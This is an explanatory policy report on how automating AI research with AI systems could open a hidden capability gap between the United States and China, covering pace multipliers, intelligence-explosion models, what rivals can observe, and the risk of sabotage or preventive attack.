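# Hidden acceleration of AI research and the risk of surprise, miscalculation and preventive attack between states

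## What is hidden AI research acceleration, and why might it endanger peace?

Hidden AI research acceleration is a speedup in AI research that comes from automating it with AI systems and that a rival state can neither observe nor measure. AI research automation means using AI systems for AI research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and proposing methods. The leading American AI companies now do this every day. They publish some figures on how much they have automated, but they choose which figures to release and when, and the figures don't establish how much faster research as a whole is moving. Some scholars of war and some AI researchers fear that AI progress this fast and this hard to gauge from outside could push rival states towards sabotage or even war. They nearly always have the United States and China in mind.

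*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, have counted uneven growth among the causes of war, because it shifts power from one state to another. In the past, a worried state could count its neighbour's ships, planes or missiles. AI capability can't be counted that way, and the tests used to measure it are imprecise.

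### How AI systems take part in AI research

Most of the work behind a new AI model is trial and error. Researchers choose an idea, write code to test it, train a small model, and examine the results. They then use the few changes that help when training a large model. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the study, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

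AI entered AI research through coding. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this happened among its staff. From 2023, they copied short snippets of code from a chatbot. By 2025 they had agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, which could edit whole files. Now the agents run the code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

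By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on how developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

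Tests that repeat the same task are better evidence than polls. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the new version must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold figure doesn't show how much a real training run would speed up. But on a narrow task with a clear goal, the models went from slightly behind a good researcher to far ahead in under a year.

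In another, more open-ended trial, Anthropic gave a team of agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

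People are still better than AI at deciding what to try next in research, but their lead is shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in a wrong direction, then asked its models for a better next step. A separate model, which could see how each session had ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

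OpenAI also reports that, by its own measurements, it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed somebody to step in at least once, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

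EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's November update, that by October agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks with no human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely by task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. OpenAI maintained that humans remain central to the work.

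It is hard to infer the speed of AI research as a whole from any of this, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a problem engineers know as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of new code became a bottleneck. Computing power is another, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its own activity figures. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei has seen the internal evidence, but he also has a company to run and a policy to promote, and outsiders have little means of checking his claim.

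### Why outsiders see less than insiders

A laboratory can use a new model internally while the public still uses the old one. Anthropic's charts of its own progress mark both internal access to Mythos Preview and its later release. OpenAI was running training experiments with its GPT-6 Astra model in July 2026, and by 7 August it had preliminary evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. The public rollout began around the start of September, days before Kahn wrote about it in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). For some weeks, then, anyone who judged OpenAI by its public products was judging it by the previous generation of models.

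Anthropic has since placed a small limit on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced voluntary steps, one of which is that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this step in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and derides it as hopelessly inadequate. A rule like this makes sense only if a new model could otherwise start helping with its successor at once.

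A laboratory can also keep a model to itself permanently. Neither its customers nor a foreign analyst who tracks releases would have reason to notice.

Outsiders can learn little from a released model about the pace of the work behind it. Public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure what a finished model can do. Anthropic points out that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that takes evidence from inside the company. METR saw some of that evidence when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relies substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions about it, whereas a foreign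 intelligence service cannot question Anthropic in this way.

OpenAI publishes its figures although no law requires it to. It says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, but it also intends to protect its security and proprietary information. Some of the most important work may also be easy to hide from everyone. Anthropic, which wants rival developers to be able to verify a joint slowdown, concedes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

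The capability gap between two states is the difference between what their best AI systems can do, whether or not those systems are public. Someone who compares only public models may overestimate or underestimate the gap without knowing which.

### The main actors

In the United States, private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do most of the AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" that companies are already funding. The US government ran the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, so it knew how far the work had got. Today the companies hold that knowledge about AI, and the government has only part of it. An analyst in Beijing has to guess both what several firms have achieved and what the US government would do with it.

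American officials have talked about AI as a race for some time. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. There are also some signs of caution. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with support for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. China has strong AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

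### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The two states might be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary somewhat. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor uses their own definition, but most describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

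The path from one to the other might be short. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems that improve the research further, at a rising rate. The companies usually call this recursive self-improvement, and by its full form they mean an AI system that designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Rendall and colleagues think today's coding agents may be an early stage of the loop.

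A state that went through such a loop first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing such power could tempt rivals to act while they still can.

An attack of that sort would be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An attack is preemptive when the attacker believes that its rival is about to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. That attack would have been preventive, because China had no bomb yet. The usual textbook case of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Israeli leaders said they expected war at any moment, although historians still argue about what Egypt intended.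 An AI project resembles the Chinese programme more than the Egyptian air force, because the rival fears the power that the project may confer later.

### The argument in four steps

The case that hidden acceleration endangers peace runs as follows.

1. Hidden acceleration can open a large capability gap between two states quickly.
2. The state that falls behind cannot see how large the gap is.
3. It may therefore fear for its survival, or misread what the other side intends.
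4. It may then sabotage the rival's AI project or attack the rival, possibly on a false belief.

A government that believes its rival is months from overwhelming power has the same motive to attack whether or not the belief is correct. Underestimating a rival is dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues describe how two states that judge the balance of power differently could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

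Authors disagree with different parts of this argument. Critics of the intelligence explosion, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, dispute the first step because they doubt that AI research can speed itself up in this way. Analysts who trust in espionage also dispute it, because they expect that spies would soon steal any breakthrough and close the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would resort to sabotage but dispute that this must end in war, because under their proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the threat of sabotage would deter bids for dominance. Rendall and colleagues think the danger is real but object to the race itself, which they think the United States could still avoid provoking.

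Much of the remaining disagreement appears in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Sarah Kreps accepts the second step but disputes that the speed in the first is dangerous, because a faster and more transparent race would shorten the period in which states have to guess. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think leading states and firms could remedy the misreading in the third step by enforcing standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI. They argue that this would ease the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. James Fearon disputes the fear for survival in the third step, since he expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible whatever AI can do. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. He contests only the fourth step, which he thinks states can prevent by protecting their facilities, threatening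 retaliation or rewarding restraint. Miles Brundage accepts nearly the whole argument, and warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

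## How quickly could a hidden speedup open a gap between two states?

Even without an intelligence explosion, a modest speedup on one side is enough to open a large gap between two states if it lasts for some months and the rival has nothing to match it.

Suppose one state starts L months ahead. The pace multiplier, m, is the number of months of progress at the earlier rate that a developer makes in one calendar month. After t months the leader has made mt months of progress, while a rival still working at the earlier rate has made t. The gap has become

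L + (m − 1)t

months of normal progress, where "normal" means the earlier rate. With a six-month lead and a multiplier of 3, the gap after half a year is 6 + (2 × 6) = 18 months.

A rival that assumes m = 1 will believe it is still six months behind. It underestimates the gap by 12 months, and the error grows by two months every month. It will also expect to reach the leader's present level in six months, when at its own pace that would take 18 months.

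The rival may also be speeding up. If its own multiplier is n, then (m − n) replaces (m − 1) in the formula, so the gap widens only if the two states progress at different rates. If both multipliers are 3, the lead stays at six months of normal progress, which the follower now covers in two calendar months.

### How fast is AI research moving now?

The newest measurement of the pace multiplier comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the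 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Over half a year, a multiplier of 2 would turn a six-month lead into 12 months, while 1.3 would turn it into about 8 and 3 into 18.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a scale can compare models that never took the same tests, and finds that it can detect rapid accelerations. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that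 the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

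The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. A foreign analyst who had seen only the public report could reasonably have assumed 1.3 or 1.9. Over a year, those assumptions differ by about seven months of normal progress.

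Individual releases are also a poor guide to the pace of progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, when Anthropic's index score jumped by about 8 points. A trend line that bends at Opus 4.6 gives a multiplier of 4.28, but one that bends a model earlier, at Opus 4.5, gives 1.86. A reply to that piece quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7, which came next, was back on the old trend, within the margin of error. An analyst who revised their view after each release would have gone from alarm to complacency within a few weeks.

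It is also unclear what should count as normal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. METR's baseline starts just before that, so Anthropic's doubling comes on top of an earlier near-doubling.

Companies report higher figures for staff productivity, but those figures don't measure the pace of AI progress. In July, METR (2026) worked out how Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output might translate into research output. Researchers spend more time on the tasks that AI has sped up, so code output grows faster than research output as a whole. In the simplest version of METR's formula, a researcher for whom coding was half the job becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This is still not the pace multiplier,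 because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic thinks doubling it would take far more, roughly ten times the uplift it observes. This disagreement alone means that the same productivity figure is compatible with a wide range of pace multipliers.

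### When AI research feeds on itself

So far m has been constant, but in an intelligence explosion it would keep rising. Whether that happens depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why the threshold for r is 1. If AI does all the research, better software yields a larger or more capable workforce from the same chips. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes more work than the one before. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress fades, and at exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate.

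In their equations, software quality A grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ, where E is research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

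The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Computing power was growing quickly in the years they studied, and some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

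To turn r into a timetable, Chan and colleagues take a starting speed from Ho and colleagues' work on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing a developer needs to train a model of given ability. At that speed, efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, or grows slightly more than sixfold a year. With average values of λ and β, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

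On the same numbers, most of the gap would open near the end. At a constant pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so a leader that finished them in 17 would gain about 23 months on a rival at normal speed. It would gain only five or six of those months in the first year and the rest in the last five months. A rival that checked after a year would find a lead not much larger than the one it already knew about.

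All of this assumes full automation, which nobody has reached. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They judge that productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed. If AI systems did reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the largest companies now employ thousands.

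MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. The amount of work AI can do is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. Once AI can do about as much research as humans, total research effort would start to grow at something like AI's rate. More chips and larger training runs contribute to that growth, so the argument does not depend on r alone.

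In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is more sceptical about the most extreme forms of growth. In equations like the one above, software quality reaches infinity on a definite date when λ exceeds β. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, but some think the curve might fit for a while. Ord objects that improvement comes in rounds, because a developer has to build a better system before that system can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below three months, a year holds at most four rounds, and finite gains from four rounds can't add up to infinity. For growth to follow the runaway curve all the way, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. For example, rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit into four years.

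Ord doubts that generation times can shrink that far, and training runs today can take three months or more. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over research from people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off as the systems approached some limit.

This would not help the rival much. Ord points out that a tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year. Over six months, that would add 54 months to the leader's advantage. He also shows that growth measured over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion is under way, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. Even the laboratory's own staff might therefore be unable to tell their government whether one has begun.

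### What could slow the loop

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion, argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, a single step that resists automation can delay all the others, and physical limits eventually stop any growth process. Thorstad adds that performance has improved much more slowly than computing power. In computer chess, an often-cited example, ratings have risen roughly linearly while hardware has improved exponentially.

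Ord has a good reply to the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line in ratings is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's point about ideas is harder to answer, but the estimates of r already include it, as β. The disagreement is about whether estimates from a period when people did the research and the number of chips grew would still hold if AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has good evidence on that. Thorstad argues against growth that continues until AI is vastly more intelligent than people, but a multiplier of 3 that lasted for six months and then collapsed would still open the 18-month gap.

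Computing power for experiments could be the tightest limit. A million AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas on would soon run out of useful work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can substitute for computing power. Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence is that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they do, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown, so the data do little to show how tightly computing power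 limits research.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which labour and computing are poor substitutes for each other. If the amount of computing stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. That cap would rule out a never-ending explosion but would not protect a rival, because a state progressing 30 times as fast as its rival would gain 29 months on it each month.

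Slow testing in the real world is a more reassuring limit. In coding and mathematics a model can try something and learn at once whether it worked, but a biology experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. A laboratory that improves its models mainly against its own tests may also end up with models that are good at those tests but worse at other work. There is some sign of this already. An item of 17 November in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes trials of six models on the institute's own work tasks. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index. METR's estimate of a doubled pace also applies to well-specified tasks, and the multiplier for messier work may be lower. So a gap of 18 months on an index could be much smaller in practice, and whether it would give the leader any power over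 its rival is a separate question.

METR (2026) reviewed many of these limits in July, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, and the chance that AI becomes good at research without becoming good at much else. It did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair. The limits make endless acceleration doubtful, but a few months of research at two or three times the old pace would not run into most of them.

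### How a follower could catch up

The formula assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, the rival can study the leader's released models, hire people who know its methods, or steal those methods. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks a description of how it works would help its competitors.

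Public models give some idea of how well followers keep up. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI analysis that found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four months. Because the leading closed models are American and Chinese laboratories make the most prominent large open ones, this gap is a rough proxy for the American lead over China, although it misses any closed Chinese models and counts open models from other countries.

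The four-month delay is measured in calendar time, so the same delay represents a larger gap in progress when research speeds up. If the leader advances at m times the old pace and a follower always reaches the leader's level d months later, the gap is m × d months of progress at the old pace. A multiplier of 3 therefore turns a four-month gap into a 12-month one, even though the follower is keeping up as well as before. The four-month figure also excludes anything the leader has not released. If the best American model stays inside the company for two months before release, the true delay is six months, and the gap at a multiplier of 3 is 18 months.

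Imitation limits the gap, however. A follower that copies the leader after a constant delay speeds up as the leader does, so the gap stops growing once the leader's pace is steady. Under the original formula, the gap keeps widening only if the leader prevents its rival from copying what it learns. The surest way to do that is not to release the model, which leaves theft as the rival's main option.

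A thief that obtained the leader's best model would close the gap in a day, provided it had enough chips to run the model. If its research then continued at the old pace while the leader's ran three times as fast, the thief would be 12 months behind again after half a year. If it used the stolen model for AI research, its work would speed up too, and the gap would reopen more slowly or not at all. The leader's government could easily miss such a theft and would then overestimate its lead.

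## What can a state see of a rival's AI research?

A state can learn a lot about the equipment its rival uses for AI research, but much less about the research itself. Chips pass through customs, new data centres appear in satellite images, and companies advertise their latest models. But the pace multiplier depends on ideas, software and unreleased models, which an outsider has to infer from indirect signs or hear about from an insider.

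| Indicator | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, and what the owners do with the rest |
| Data centre construction | Location, size and likely opening date | Which projects will run there |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Whether they serve customers or do research |
| Published papers | Methods, and what research teams are interested in | Anything a company holds back |
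| Released models | What the rival's public systems can do | Stronger internal models, and how much the developer copied |
| Hiring | Which problems a laboratory is working on | Research by AI agents |
| Human and cyber espionage | Potentially anything, including internal test scores | Varies, and reports may be old, partial or planted |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

A handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate where the chips go from sales and trade records. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. They also report that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a year-old count misses more than half of the current total.

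Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had taken $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. So even smuggling can show up in trade data, though nobody can be sure how much is missing from them.

A large data centre is hard to hide. It needs land, cooling equipment and a connection to the grid, and it takes many months to build. Studying one doesn't require a spy agency, and Epoch AI has studied one of China's largest. An analyst can estimate how many chips a building could hold from its cooling equipment and power supply, and roughly how many are running from its electricity use. But chips use electricity whether they are answering customers' questions or running experiments, and satellite images and grid data don't show which.

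This mattered less when the biggest training run usually produced the best model, because a count of chips was also a rough measure of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how AI laws around the world relied on that link between scale and ability just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

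### Papers, models and job adverts

Published papers reveal methods, but often not how well they work in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. Only a company that has tried the technique in a large run would know how much more it helps there.

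A rival can learn far more about a model once it is released. A foreign laboratory can test the model on any task, and if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the laboratory can also study its internal workings. The price can also hint at the model's size. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggests that it is about five times larger.

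Analysts still disagree about how far apart the United States and China are. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China three to twelve months behind. If the leader's research is moving at twice its earlier pace, that lag equals 6 to 24 months of progress at the earlier pace.

It is also unclear how much of China's progress is its own. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. American intelligence and security agencies gave a similar warning in September (Kelley, 2026). A laboratory that reached a high score by distillation may not get much further without a new model to copy, so its score would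 overstate the strength of its own research.

Job adverts can reveal what a team does. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites a vacancy as its evidence of what a British government team on AI trends does. But staff numbers are becoming a worse guide to research effort, because they don't include AI agents. At OpenAI, agents already put in more workdays than people do.

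### The surprise at DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

Many American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for Stanford's Hoover Institution. US export controls kept the best chips out of China, which made the assumption look safe. But the *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, an American policy group, said that the United States led in model performance "for now" and that China was better organised to pursue AGI.

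Much of the relevant information was already public. DeepSeek had offered a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it released V3, the base model for R1, with a detailed report on its training. In the report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. When the figure became famous in January, many commentators took it for the cost of the whole project.

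According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, DeepSeek's R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress through papers, patents and commercial activity. They blame the surprise partly on officials, who seldom talked to those researchers, and partly on China watchers' lack of imagination. Chinese engineers who could not get the best chips tailored their software to the chips they had, an old practice that had gone out of fashion as computing got cheaper, and few outsiders expected it to return. DeepSeek's V3 was not obscure, although the telling papers are always easier to pick out once the outcome is known.

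### Why warnings fail

Langan Riekhof and Lin draw several explanations for strategic surprise from earlier cases. A rival may deceive its observers, as Russia did by making its preparations to invade Ukraine look like exercises. Observers may dismiss signs of an event they have ruled out. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Leaders may also be too busy with current events to think about something that seems unlikely, or the information may be scattered among agencies that don't share it.

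The surprise over R1 best fits the Tet pattern, though some of the information was also scattered. The American error over Iraq is just as relevant to AI. In 2002, US intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein had a history of deceiving inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programmes. Analysts who know that a rival hides things may assume the worst about what they cannot see, and officials embarrassed by R1 could overestimate the next Chinese laboratory in the same way.

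As one remedy, Langan Riekhof and Lin propose giving scientists the rival's constraints and asking how they would get around them. Scientists in such an exercise might well have anticipated DeepSeek's approach. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want a permanent devil's advocate among decision makers, and reviews of why leaders ignored a warning as well as why analysts missed a sign.

They are more optimistic, and think that papers, patents and commercial activity provide ample early warning of new technologies and that the hard part is sorting through the information. DeepSeek's R1 supports this view, but DeepSeek published its methods. The view is less convincing for a laboratory that keeps its best methods and models secret.

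### What leaves little physical trace

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders could not have established this from published material, and public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

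California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their laws on frontier models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out. That is not an enormous amount of computing by current standards. A cluster of 30,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 could perform that many operations in a little over three months, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. China has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which is far more than such a cluster provides.

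Anyone who overestimated the computing power behind Claude probably also underestimated Anthropic's algorithms, because they attributed gains from better methods to chips. A foreign analyst who made this mistake would also have overestimated how many chips their own country needed to catch up.

Anthropic's statement that most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs leaves some gaps. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the statement bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power, but a reply from Vladimir Nesov notes that it covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for it, and the company has been asking since June for a lower legal threshold of 10^25. However, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,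 as saying that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers. McCandlish also accepted that publishing the figures was a competitive disadvantage, which is why laboratories usually keep them secret.

Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments need so much of it. A chip count therefore helps show how much research a country could do, but it is a poor guide to how good the resulting models are.

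The effects of a rival's new algorithms are hard to measure from outside. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year. Its own estimate, which covers a later period and more stages of training, is 16-fold to 60-fold. After one year, a result that used to take 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25 at the threefold rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the 60-fold rate. Two analysts using those two rates would disagree by a factor of 20 about how much computing a rival needs to catch up.

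Kaplan's charts include scores for three models that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 reports that they scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, scored 179.4, so Anthropic had had a better model since September. Its public models gained 9.5 points between June and November. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November model represents three or four months of progress. If the hidden lead was similar in May, the four-month delay of open models was closer to eight months.

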